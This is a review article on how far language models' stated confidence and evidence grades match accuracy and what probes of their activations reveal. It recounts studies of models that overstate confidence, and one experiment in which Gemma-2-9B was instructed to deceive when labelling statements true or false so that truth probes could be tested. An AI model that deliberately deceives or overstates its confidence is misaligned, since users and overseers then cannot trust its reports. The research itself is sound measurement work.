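# Whether language models' stated grades and confidence can be trusted, and how they compare with internal representations

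## Stated grades, stated confidence and what can be read from inside a model

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce writing one piece at a time. People use these models to answer questions, summarise research and assess other people's writing, and they often ask for a judgement of reliability as well. A doctor might ask how strong the evidence for a treatment is and get the word "moderate". An analyst might ask for a forecast and get an answer with "90% sure" attached. Someone then has to decide whether to act on the answer, check it or discard it, based on a word or number that the model generated in the same way as the rest of its text.

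Researchers with access to a model's internal computations can also estimate the same quantity by training a small classifier on them and using its prediction instead of the model's statement. The classifier is often more accurate. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) reports this for grades of medical evidence, and *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) reports it for 50 models that compare pairs of answers. It is harder to tell whether a model therefore "knows" more than it states.

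Stated confidence, a judge's verdict and a stated grade are each checked against a different standard. *Stated confidence* is a probability or degree of certainty that the model's own answer is correct. If a model answers with 95% confidence that Canberra is the capital of Australia, anyone can look up whether that is correct. A model acting as a *judge* assesses text by someone else, often another model, for instance by picking the better of two answers. Its verdict counts as right when it matches the choice of human raters, who do not always agree with each other. A *stated grade* such as "low" describes how well research supports a claim, and it is right when it matches the grade a formal rating scheme would give. A model can also be 95% confident that the evidence for a claim is weak, and a reader who notices only the 95% may mistake it for confidence in the claim.

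### Evidence strength and truth

A claim can be well supported and still be false. Medicine has many examples, in which doctors adopted a practice on what looked like good evidence and a later randomised trial found that it did not help. Tayebi Arasteh's collection of clinical claims includes 395 of these reversals. Each is labelled "false" but keeps the grade it seemed to deserve before the trial, which is nearly always "high". A claim can also be true but weakly supported, as when the only evidence is one small trial whose result larger trials later confirm.

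A test of stated grades needs labels for how strong the evidence is. Labels for whether claims are true can't replace them, because a model could be excellent at telling true medical claims from false ones and still grade evidence badly. Similarly, a classifier that appears to detect strong evidence may only be detecting truth, since the two usually occur together.

### Asking the model

The simplest request is a *zero-shot* prompt, which contains an instruction and perhaps a list of permitted answers, but no worked examples. A *few-shot* prompt puts labelled examples before the same instruction. In Tayebi Arasteh's test, the zero-shot prompt was an instruction to rate the evidence as high, moderate, low or very low, and the few-shot prompt added eight graded claims, two for each grade. The examples give the model more text to work from, which may show what "low" means in a particular scheme,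 but they do not change its parameters, the numbers set during training.

Researchers also choose when to ask for confidence. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, asked models for their probability of success before they attempted a question and again after they answered, and scored the two replies separately. Wording may also matter. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that most benchmarks of stated confidence use a single prompt template, which assumes that phrasing makes no difference. A published score therefore applies to a model with a particular prompt, and a different prompt could give a different score.

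### Activations, token probabilities and probes

Models read and write in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. For each token the model computes a long list of numbers, a vector, and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of research on the internals of models, write this as a running sum. In simplified form:

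h_ℓ = h_0 + (update from layer 1) + … + (update from layer ℓ)

Here h_0 represents the token itself and h_ℓ is the vector after layer ℓ. These vectors, the model's *activations*, differ for every input, while the parameters stay fixed after training.

After the last layer, the model turns the vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. These *token probabilities* determine what it writes next. When a model acts as a judge, it gives some probability to "A" and some to "B", but the user normally sees only the one the model writes.

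A token probability is different from a stated confidence, though the two are easily confused. If a model writes "90%", its stated confidence is 0.9, but it might have given the token "90" a probability of 0.4, with the rest spread over "85", "95" and other numbers. The 0.4 measures only how likely the model was to write "90". Token probabilities also depend on phrasing. A model may divide its probability between "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra", although both give the same answer.

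Token probabilities come from the end of the model's computation, and the activations hold more information. *What do your logits know?* (2026) lists earlier findings in which researchers recovered from activations the grammatical structure of sentences and the correct answers to questions that a model had got wrong. Researchers usually do this with a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts a property from activations. A property is *decodable* if a probe can predict it better than chance.

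To build a probe for the correctness of answers, a researcher puts a set of questions to the model and marks each answer as correct (z = 1) or wrong (z = 0). For each question the researcher also saves the activation vector h from one layer, usually at the last token. The probe turns h into a probability that the answer is correct:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The vector w has one weight for each number in h. The product w·h is the sum of each number times its weight, and b is a constant. The function σ converts the total, w·h + b, into a probability between 0 and 1. A total of 0 gives 0.50, 2.2 gives 0.90 and −2.2 gives 0.10. Fitting the probe means searching for the w and b that bring p close to 1 for correct answers and close to 0 for wrong ones. This does not change the language model. For a property with four values, such as an evidence grade, the probe has a separate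 set of weights for each value.

The probe then has to predict the labels of examples that were not used to fit it. If h holds 4,000 numbers and there are 1,000 training examples, some choice of weights will almost always reproduce the training labels perfectly, even if those labels are random. Kale used 1,800 examples in each subject area, 60% for fitting and 40% for testing. Trying many layers creates another problem, because the best of many scores is partly luck. Tayebi Arasteh dealt with this by fitting probes on one set of claims, choosing the layer on a second and reporting results on a third.

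A good score on new examples still needs interpreting. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, describes several checks. One is to train the same kind of probe on a randomised version of the model, whose activations still contain a fair amount of decodable information. Another is to assign labels at random and test the probe on them, since any success must come from memorising. Linear probes like the one above tend to pass this second check better than more flexible classifiers, which is one reason to prefer them.

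None of these checks removes the probe's information advantage over the model's own statement. The probe is trained on about a thousand labelled examples from the dataset, from which it can learn, among other things, how often the model is wrong there, while a model answering a zero-shot prompt is given no examples. This difference may account for part of any *stated-decoded gap* (the probe's score minus the score of the model's own statement on the same items).

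Probes also require activations, which companies do not normally release for their commercial models. Kale could test only the stated confidence of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and trained probes on five open models with up to 32 billion parameters. Probe results from open models are indirect evidence about the commercial models most people use.

### Measuring accuracy and confidence

*Accuracy* is the share of items that a model or probe gets right. It means little without a comparison. With four grades, random guessing is right 25% of the time, but one grade is often much more common than the others. In Tayebi Arasteh's test set, 1,501 of the 3,093 claims have the grade "low", so a program that always outputs "low" reaches an accuracy of 48.5%. This is the *constant-answer baseline*. If a grader doesn't beat it, accuracy alone doesn't show that the grader can grade.

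Confidence values need other measures. *Calibration* is agreement between confidence and the share of correct answers: of all the answers stated at 70%, about 70% should be right. The forecasting model that Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, tested was overconfident in this sense, since the answers it stated at 93% were right 70% of the time. The usual summary is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). It sorts answers into bins of similar confidence and averages the mismatch over the bins:

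ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here N is the total number of answers, n_b the number in bin b, acc(b) the share of those that are correct and conf(b) their average confidence. Zero is the best value. The *Brier score* works on single answers. It is the average squared distance between the confidence p_i and the outcome y_i, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/N) Σ_i (p_i − y_i)²

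Lower is better here too, and a confident mistake costs far more than a hesitant one.

*Discrimination* is how well the confidence values rank correct answers above wrong ones. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures this as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

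If a model gets 60 of 100 answers right and states 90% confidence in each, all the answers fall into one bin and the ECE is |0.60 − 0.90| = 0.30. Every pair of a correct and a wrong answer is tied, so the AUROC is 0.5. If the model instead states 60% for every answer, the ECE drops to 0 because 60% of the answers are correct. The AUROC stays at 0.5 because the stated confidence is still the same for correct and wrong answers.

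| Confidence stated for 100 answers, 60 of them correct | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for all | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 60% for all | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 90% for 50 answers (45 correct), 30% for the other 50 (15 correct) | 0 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| 99% for the first 50 of these, 95% for the other 50 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.81 |

The second and third rows both have a perfect ECE, but only the third helps someone decide which answers to check. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* criticises ECE on these grounds. The fourth row is very overconfident, yet it ranks the answers exactly as well as the third. Anyone with enough labelled examples could turn the fourth row into the third by mapping 99% to 90% and 95% to 30%. Such *recalibration* cannot produce a ranking in the first row, where every answer has the same number.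 The second row's perfect ECE also depends on the set of questions. On a harder set, with 30% of the answers correct, stating 60% throughout would give an ECE of 0.30 again.

A grade such as "moderate" is not a percentage, so ECE and the Brier score do not apply to it directly. Researchers compare stated grades with the correct ones using accuracy and rank correlation. Rank correlation is close to 1 when higher stated grades go with stronger evidence and close to 0 when the two are unrelated. For a probe that gives a probability to each of four grades, researchers can compute an AUROC for each grade against the other three and average the results.

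### Decodable, influential and used

A high AUROC for a probe shows only that a property can be decoded from the model's activations. Mukherjee and Sitaram distinguish this from the claim that changing those activations changes the model's output, and from the claim that the model used the property when it produced the output in question. Each of the three claims needs different evidence.

When a probe predicts that an answer is wrong but the model has stated 90% confidence, the probe may be responding to rare words in the question, because questions with rare words tend to be harder. Even if the activations do carry something closer to doubt, the later layers may not use it when the model writes its number. Barez and colleagues give both possibilities as reasons why probe accuracy cannot show what a model relies on.

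To test whether activations influence a model's output, researchers change them while the model runs. Steering adds a vector v to the activations h, giving h + αv, where α sets the strength. Ablation removes a component of h, and patching replaces part of h with activations from a different input. If the output changes in the expected direction, and random changes of similar size have much less effect, the activations have some causal influence.

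Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used ablation to compare what a probe detects with what affects the output. They instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google, to deceive when labelling factual statements "True" or "False", and took an existing probe for truth. A second network split the model's activations into thousands of component directions, or features. The researchers ranked the features by how closely they matched the probe's weights, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only about 12% of the top features appeared in both rankings. Removing features from that overlap flipped the answer on 13% to 27% of statements, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. The gap was smaller when they ranked features on half of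 the statements and tested on the other half (12% against 8.5%), so the order of the results is more reliable than their size. Removing the features also did not make the model more truthful. In a test on 800 statements, it changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way.

Activations can also influence a model's output when probes can recover little from them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes a vision model that counts objects. In the middle layers, patching the activations at the objects' positions changed the model's count, though probes could recover little about the number from those activations. In the final layer, probes recovered the number well, but patching had no effect.

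Use is the hardest of the three claims to establish. A steering vector can alter several features at once, or act through a route the model does not ordinarily take, so changing the output does not show how the model produced the original one. A null result is also inconclusive, because a model may carry the same information in more than one place. Mukherjee and Sitaram claim decodability and influence for the judges they studied, but explicitly do not claim use.

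Whether a model uses a signal that can be decoded from its internals matters more for some purposes than others. A hospital that wants to send doubtful summaries to a human checker needs a decodable signal that works on its own documents, whether or not the model uses it. Someone who claims that a model registered the weakness of the evidence and still stated "high" needs evidence that the model used the signal.

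## Testing stated confidence against correct answers

The most direct way to check a model's stated confidence is to ask it questions with known answers, have it give a confidence with each answer, and compare those confidences with whether the answers were correct. This requires only sending text to the model and reading its replies, so it also works on commercial models whose activations researchers cannot probe.

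### The first studies, 2022 to 2024

Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, had a model propose an answer to a question, then gave it back the question and answer and recorded the probability it assigned to the token "True". Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, instead had the model state its confidence in the text. They fine-tuned GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to write a percentage such as "61%" with its answer. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) credit both studies with showing that models can express calibrated confidence under suitable conditions.

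Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, skipped the special training and asked models to give, in a single reply, a best guess and the probability that it was correct. The stated probabilities were better calibrated than probabilities estimated from ten sampled answers. However, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, tested models such as GPT-4 and found that stated confidence was too high and that agreement among several sampled answers was a better guide. According to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), Xiong and colleagues also found no single strategy for prompting, sampling and scoring that worked across models and datasets. The results of Ni and colleagues (2024) favoured token probabilities for less common questions. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, reviewed twelve such comparisons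 and found that they differed both in their conclusions and in how they obtained the token-based number.

Newer versions of some commercial models state much better calibrated confidence than earlier ones, but newer tests also show that results depend heavily on exactly how the model is asked.

### Confidence near the maximum

Many models state near-certainty for almost every answer. *Screen Before You Interpret* (2026) reports that the median model gave a confidence of at least 90 out of 100 on 91% of one set of questions, and on 93% of a sample from MMLU, a widely used test of school and professional knowledge. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) asked Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, 1,000 trivia questions, using a minimal prompt for its confidence as a percentage. The model stated near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of them and got 57.2% right.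 The AUROC of its stated confidence was 0.554, barely better than chance. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) cites earlier studies that found models acting as judges are overconfident too.

This pattern makes a threshold in the middle of the scale useless, because someone who sends every answer below 50 to a human checker would send almost nothing. *Screen Before You Interpret* applied a validity check to 33 models at different cut points. With the cut at 50, stated confidence failed the check for 24 models. With a cut between 90 and 95, where the models divide their answers, it passed for 28 or 29. So the difference between 90 and 97 can carry information even when both numbers are far too high. On the same questions, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.765 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and of 0.745 and 0.769 for two other models. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence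 via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) reports a similar 0.751 for a Gemini model on medical exam questions. These values are well above chance (0.5) but far from a perfect ranking (1).

When many answers have the same stated confidence, a user can't rank them finely. One remedy is to average the numbers the model could have stated, weighted by their token probabilities. Suppose a model writes "90" but gave "90" a probability of 0.6, "80" a probability of 0.3 and "95" a probability of 0.1. The weighted average is 87.5, while another answer also stated at 90 may average 84. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* tested a version of this on four datasets. The method raised the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, which tracks accuracy as a user discards the least confident answers, by 2.3 points without extra computation. It requires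 token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

### ConfidenceBench

ffrench-Constant and colleagues wrote 200 multiple-choice questions and kept them private, so that no model could have trained on them. A quarter are spatial puzzles, such as where a marble ends up after someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug over. Another quarter are calculations in which one slip gives a plausible wrong answer. The rest ask for a specific word from a well-known book, or for facts that nobody could work out without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The prompt asks for a letter and a whole number from 0 to 100, and explains that 100 means certainty, 50 a coin flip and 25 a random guess among the four options. Fifteen models answered every question three times. One human volunteer also answered them,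 with internet access and one minute per question.

The main measure is the Brier score. Guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence gives a score of 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875, which ffrench-Constant and colleagues use as their baseline. Five of the fifteen models did worse.

That baseline is the same for accurate and inaccurate models, although the Brier score depends on accuracy as well as confidence. A model with accuracy a that stated a as its confidence in every answer would score a(1 − a), even if it could not tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The last column of the table shows this score, calculated from the published accuracies.

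| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score from always stating own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.141 | 0.149 | 0.190 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
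| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The first three rows have nearly the same Brier score for different reasons. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score comes more from getting answers right, and its confidence improves on the constant by only 0.040. The improvement is 0.079 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.103 for the volunteer, who got fewer answers right but was better at judging which ones were right. Gemini 2.5 Pro would have done equally well by stating 69% every time. The two leading models have lower Brier scores than the human, but the difference of 0.002 is smaller than the variation between their runs, and one volunteer is a weak baseline.

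Newer versions of Claude Opus did better than older ones, but the recent Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the worst of all. Its stated values cluster near 25 and between 80 and 100, with little relation to whether the answer was right. Claude Opus 4.6 used the whole range, whereas models in other tests gave values almost uniformly in the 90s. The difference may be partly because the prompt explains what 25, 50 and 100 mean and because a model can recognise that it would have to guess on many of the questions. ffrench-Constant and colleagues caution that the numbers may partly reflect how well a model follows instructions. On the "unknowable" questions, the better models gave about 25% but were right more often than that, so either they had more relevant information than their stated confidence reflected or the wrong options were easy to rule out. The benchmark reports no AUROC.

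### Thirty models and their token probabilities

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, tested whether stated confidence agrees with the probabilities a model computes as it answers, using 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. On eight classification tasks, each model chose from a fixed list of answers and stated its confidence from 0 to 10. The researchers divided that number by 10 and compared it with the token probability of the chosen answer, rescaled so that the probabilities of all the options added up to 1.

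Across individual questions, the average correlation between the two was only 0.135. A user deciding which of ten answers to check needs agreement at this level. Averages over whole tasks and prompts gave a much higher correlation, 0.483, but most of that came from mixing two kinds of model. Instruction-tuned models, which have been further trained to follow requests, had higher values on both measures than base models, which have only learned to continue text. That difference is enough to produce a correlation when the averages are pooled. The correlation was 0.26 within the base models and about zero within the instruction-tuned models.

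Instruction-tuned models were also worse calibrated than base models, with an average ECE of 0.287 for stated confidence against 0.191. Their stated confidence correlated slightly more with token probabilities (0.172 against 0.118), though that difference could be chance. Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the variation to how widely the stated values spread. If a model writes 9 or 10 every time, its stated confidence can't reflect differences between questions, whatever its token probabilities are. A wider spread went with a higher correlation but also with a larger gap between stated confidence and token probability, so it helps with ranking but not with calibration.

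On two tasks with free-text answers, Zhang and colleagues used *semantic entropy* instead of token probabilities. It measures how much the meaning of a model's answer varies when the model answers the same question several times. The researcher groups answers with the same meaning, estimates the probability p_c of each group c, and computes

SE = −Σ_c p_c log p_c

Semantic entropy is 0 if every sampled answer means "Canberra", and 1 bit if half mean "Canberra" and half mean "Sydney". *Read Your Own Mind* (2025) describes the resulting scores as better calibrated than those from asking the model whether its answer was right. Zhang and colleagues sampled five answers per question and found that stated confidence usually matched semantic entropy more closely in instruction-tuned models than in base models. The match was closer on trivia questions than on questions about a conversation, where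 the right answer depends more on context.

A low correlation between stated confidence and token probabilities does not show which is wrong, and token probabilities can also be unreliable. In *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026), the average entropy of the token probabilities was below 0.01 bits in 32 of 35 combinations of model and dataset, so the models put almost all the probability on one token at each step. Semantic entropy still gave a useful signal in those cases, but it always required generating more text.

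Weak stated confidence can still be useful when combined across many answers. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, answer each question 16 times. The most common answer was right 73.1% of the time. Weighting each answer by the model's stated confidence raised this to 78.3% with a 0-to-10 scale and 75.3% with a three-level scale in words. The test covered one model on eight tasks, so it mainly illustrates that a score can help rank answers without being a trustworthy probability.

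### Changing the question, the scale and the answer string

*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* tested whether different ways of asking a model for its confidence measure the same thing. It used five Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion parameters and a total of 15,000 factual questions and mathematics problems. The models expressed confidence in three formats: a whole number from 0 to 100, one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and a choice between answering and passing. In the third format, a correct answer scored 1 point, a wrong answer −2 and a pass 0.

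If the three formats measured one underlying confidence, a question that scored high in one should score high in the others. The minimum rank correlation, set before the study was run, was 0.60. The measured correlations were 0.126 between the number and the labels, 0.247 between the labels and the decision to pass, and −0.069 between the number and the decision to pass. On the number scale, 13,121 of the 15,000 replies were 90 or higher. Under the scoring rule, answering raises the expected score when p − 2(1 − p) is positive, where p is the chance of being right, so a model should answer when p is above two thirds. A model that was 90% sure should therefore always answer, yet on these questions the models passed 26.8% of the time. Models this small may not work out the rule, so the result could reflect poor arithmetic as well as a meaningless confidence number. Either way, a user would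 get a different impression of the same model's reliability from each format. The base model used only two of the five labels, which left too little variation to analyse.

Zhang and colleagues found that adding a sentence before the question raised the model's stated confidence and weakened its relation to token probabilities, whether the sentence was criticism, approval or irrelevant text. Telling the model to base its number on its final-layer probabilities made no significant difference. When the prompt contained worked examples with identical confidence scores, the model's own scores bunched together. Examples with close but not identical scores preserved more of the ranking.

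A model asked repeatedly for the same rating gives different numbers. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* found that a Claude model's ratings of the same question varied about six times as much on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, as on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Confidence stated in words must also be translated into a probability, and a model and its reader can attach different probabilities to the same word. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that models assign higher probabilities than people do to both positive and negative expressions, and that neither asking for explanations nor using a larger model reliably fixed this.

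The exact wording of an answer also affects the confidence a model states. Kim and Kang showed a model an answer as if it were the model's own guess and had it write only the probability. On TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions with several accepted spellings for each answer, the main reference spelling received 0.114 more confidence on average than the first alternative spelling, although both were correct. The reference answer received only 0.056 more than a plausible wrong answer taken from another model, and in 46% of pairs the two received exactly the same confidence. On TriviaQA, the wrong answer received slightly more confidence than the alternative spelling. Clearly absurd answers, such as the answer to a different question, received an average confidence of 0.183, so the models do respond to content, but mostly to whether an answer looks like the right kind of thing for the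 question.

On questions a model had got wrong, it gave its own answer 0.044 more confidence than another model's wrong answer and about as much as the correct one. Asking a model how likely an answer from elsewhere is to be right is therefore a different test from asking it for an answer and a confidence together.

*Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) concludes from similar tests that confidence methods that do well on calibration or discrimination can still give scores that change with the wording of the prompt, or that stay the same when the answer changes.

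### When the comparison with token probabilities reverses

The early studies disagreed about whether stated or token-based confidence is better. Kim and Kang show that the same answers can support either conclusion. They used five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions, which gives 20 combinations. Each model answered under a prompt that requested a short guess and the probability that it was correct. The researchers then froze the answer, the stated confidence and the mark for correctness, and changed only the text in front of the answer when they computed its token score:

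token score = (p_1 × p_2 × … × p_n)^(1/n)

Here p_i is the probability of the i-th token of the answer, given everything before it. Taking the root keeps answers from scoring low just because they are long. The table gives averages over the 20 combinations. The stated confidence is the same in every row, so its AUROC is always 0.702.

| Text before the answer when computing the token score | Mean token score | AUROC of token score | Better at ranking |
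|---|---|---|---|
| The question followed by "Answer:" | 0.149 | 0.568 | Stated |
| The same, with "Answer:" moved to the start of the model's reply | 0.185 | 0.549 | Stated |
| An instruction to give only a short guess | 0.562 | 0.722 | Token |
| The full original prompt, including the request for a probability | 0.732 | 0.757 | Token |

Stated confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones better than the token score does with the bare question, but worse with the original prompt. The better measure changed between prompts in 13 of 20 individual combinations, and in 8 of those the evidence was clear under both prompts. Recalibration cannot explain the change, because AUROC, the measure of ranking used here, depends only on the order of the scores.

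Most of the change comes from the instruction to keep the answer short, probably because the model tends to answer a bare question in a full sentence, which lowers the probability of a one-word answer. Asking for a probability had almost no effect on the ranking, so two studies that both leave out that request can still reach opposite results.

Calibration reverses for another reason. The mean token score was below the share of correct answers in 18 of the 20 combinations with the bare question, and above it in all 20 with the original prompt. Low scores happen to be closer to the share of correct answers when a model gets most questions wrong, and high scores usually are when it gets most of them right. The signal with the lower ECE changed in 8 combinations, and the change was clear in all 8.

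The marking rule can also affect whether stated confidence or token scores have the lower ECE. Kim and Kang normally accepted an answer if it contained the reference answer or the reference answer contained it. Requiring an exact match lowered average accuracy from 49% to 39% on three of the datasets. When the prompt was just the question, this brought accuracy closer to the low token scores and further from the high stated confidence, so the comparison shifted towards token scores in every case. For three of the models on SciQ, a set of science questions, the stricter rule changed which measure had the lower ECE. The way of computing ECE mattered much less.

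The reversal also appears in larger models, and the shift was at least as large in four models of 14 to 72 billion parameters. The shift was much weaker in multiple-choice form, where the model answers with a single letter and phrasing matters little, and the better ranking never changed. When a model is checking its own work, Kim and Kang recommend computing the token score in the prompt that produced the answer. A recalibration fitted in one context also failed in the other, raising the Brier score by about 0.05 to 0.15.

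### What answers alone leave open

None of these tests shows whether a model has better information than it reports. If it states 95% for every answer, it may have no signal of which answers are wrong, or it may have one that doesn't affect the stated confidence, and the output would be the same in either case.

Token probabilities can sometimes rule out the first possibility. Cacioli computed the entropy of Gemma 3 4B's first-token probabilities on the same trivia questions. The entropy had an AUROC of 0.701, compared with 0.554 for the stated confidence, so the model's output probabilities held information about correctness that its stated percentages did not. But Kim and Kang's comparison shows that a poor result for token probabilities would not have meant the information was absent.

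*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* also compares stated confidence with agreement among ten sampled answers and with a probe. It splits the Brier score into parts:

Brier ≈ reliability error − resolution + a(1 − a)

Reliability error is a squared form of the mismatch that ECE measures. Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between high- and low-confidence bins. The term *a* is overall accuracy. On 842 questions with all three signals, 28% of the answers were correct.

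| Signal | ECE | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence (five labels) | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.068 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence has the best ECE and the worst Brier score. The confidence values appear to have been recalibrated, which would explain why models so prone to writing "90" look so well calibrated. In nine of the ten combinations of model and question type behind these figures, the recalibrated values never exceeded 0.50. They stay near the average accuracy and do a poor job of separating right answers from wrong ones.

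In the same paper, the average difference between stated confidence and agreement among samples was −0.006. The paper's first analysis had appeared to show that models understate their knowledge, because it found 90 cases of low stated confidence with high agreement and only 9 of the reverse. But those counts depended on a cutoff of 0.5 between "low" and "high", which the recalibrated statements almost never crossed.

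Its probes used the model's activations, before the model had written anything, to predict whether its ten sampled answers would agree. This worked from about 7% of the way through the layers for factual questions and from about 28% for mathematics, though the clearer version of that finding came from a follow-up designed after the first results were known. Agreement doesn't establish correctness, because a model can be consistently wrong. In 9 of 11 tests on factual questions, the probe at the layer where the signal first appeared also did no better than a classifier that counted the words in the question, without using the model's activations.

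## Comparing stated confidence with probes of the same model

Researchers can check whether a model's activations hold more information about its errors than its stated confidence does. They can score both the stated confidence and a probe of the activations on the same answers, so that neither is tested on easier questions.

### Earlier probes for truth and correctness

*The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) trained a classifier on a model's activations to predict whether a statement was true. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns et al., 2023) searched activations for a direction that tracks truth without using labels, relying on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad et al., 2025) found that information about errors is concentrated in the activations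 of particular tokens, and that a model can give a wrong answer while its activations encode the right one.

Few of these studies compared a probe with the model's stated confidence. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* names Mahaut and colleagues (2024) as the closest precedent, because they scored stated confidence, token probabilities and probes on the same items. Most earlier work also measured only discrimination, as Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*. Good discrimination does not show whether a probe's output can be used as a probability.

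### The forecasting study

Sarfati and colleagues made both comparisons on an 8-billion-parameter forecasting model. The company Eternis had built it by further training the open model Qwen3-8B with rewards for good forecasts. The questions concern real events, such as where a court hearing would take place, and most prompts include summaries of five news articles. The model reasons in writing, gives a short answer and states the probability that the answer is right. The prompt includes the rule that a version of the Brier score will determine the model's reward.

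The researchers trained their probes on one answer to each of about 52,000 questions, holding back a tenth of them to decide when to stop training. The test set had 302 other questions, which the model answered ten times each.

A reasoning text can run to thousands of tokens, so the probe needs a way to condense their activation vectors, x_1 to x_N, into a fixed set of numbers, φ. Sarfati and colleagues tried three:

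- Mean pooling takes the plain average: φ = (1/N) Σ_i x_i.
- Attention pooling takes a weighted average: φ = Σ_i a_i x_i. The weights a_i add up to 1, and the probe learns which tokens should get the largest ones.
- Covariance pooling first reduces each vector to two short lists of numbers, u_i and v_i, and then averages their products: φ = (1/N) Σ_i u_i v_iᵀ. The result shows which activation patterns tend to occur together.

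After that, each works like a simple linear probe. Attention probes ranked answers well but were overconfident. Covariance probes ranked them about equally well and were better calibrated, so the researchers chose a covariance probe at layer 21 that covers the reasoning up to its end.

They repeated the comparison on GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, two general-purpose models from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. For these models, they trained the probes on 11,835 answers, used 1,930 others to choose among the probes, and tested on 2,960.

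| Model | AUROC, probe | AUROC, stated | ECE, probe | ECE, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B forecaster | 0.756 | 0.758 | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.768 | 0.669 | 0.054 | 0.287 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.783 | 0.691 | 0.102 | 0.255 |

The forecaster's stated probabilities and the probe's probabilities ranked right answers above wrong ones equally well, but the probe's were better calibrated. The stated probabilities were nearly accurate below 50% and much too high above it. Answers given a 75% probability were right 44% of the time, and those given 93% were right 70% of the time. The probe's probabilities stayed close to the share of correct answers across the whole range.

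The forecaster's result may somewhat overstate the probe's advantage. Sarfati and colleagues scored 756 probes on the same 302 test questions, one for every combination of layer, pooling method and position in the reasoning, and appear to have picked their probe from among these. The advantage was smaller but persisted on questions from other sources. The probe's ECE was 0.064 against 0.089 on sports questions, and 0.140 against 0.178 on questions from Al Jazeera news.

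The researchers avoided this problem with the GLM probes by choosing them on separate questions. However, the reasoning texts often contained a draft answer or a probability before the final answer, which a probe could have detected. When texts of this kind were excluded, the probe's AUROC for GLM-4.5-Air was 0.110 higher than that of the stated confidence (95% interval 0.069 to 0.149). For GLM-4.7-Flash, only 423 answers remained, and the difference was 0.055 (95% interval −0.006 to 0.111). The evidence that the probe ranks answers better is therefore solid for GLM-4.5-Air and inconclusive for GLM-4.7-Flash, though both models show a large difference in calibration.

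### Recalibrating the stated number

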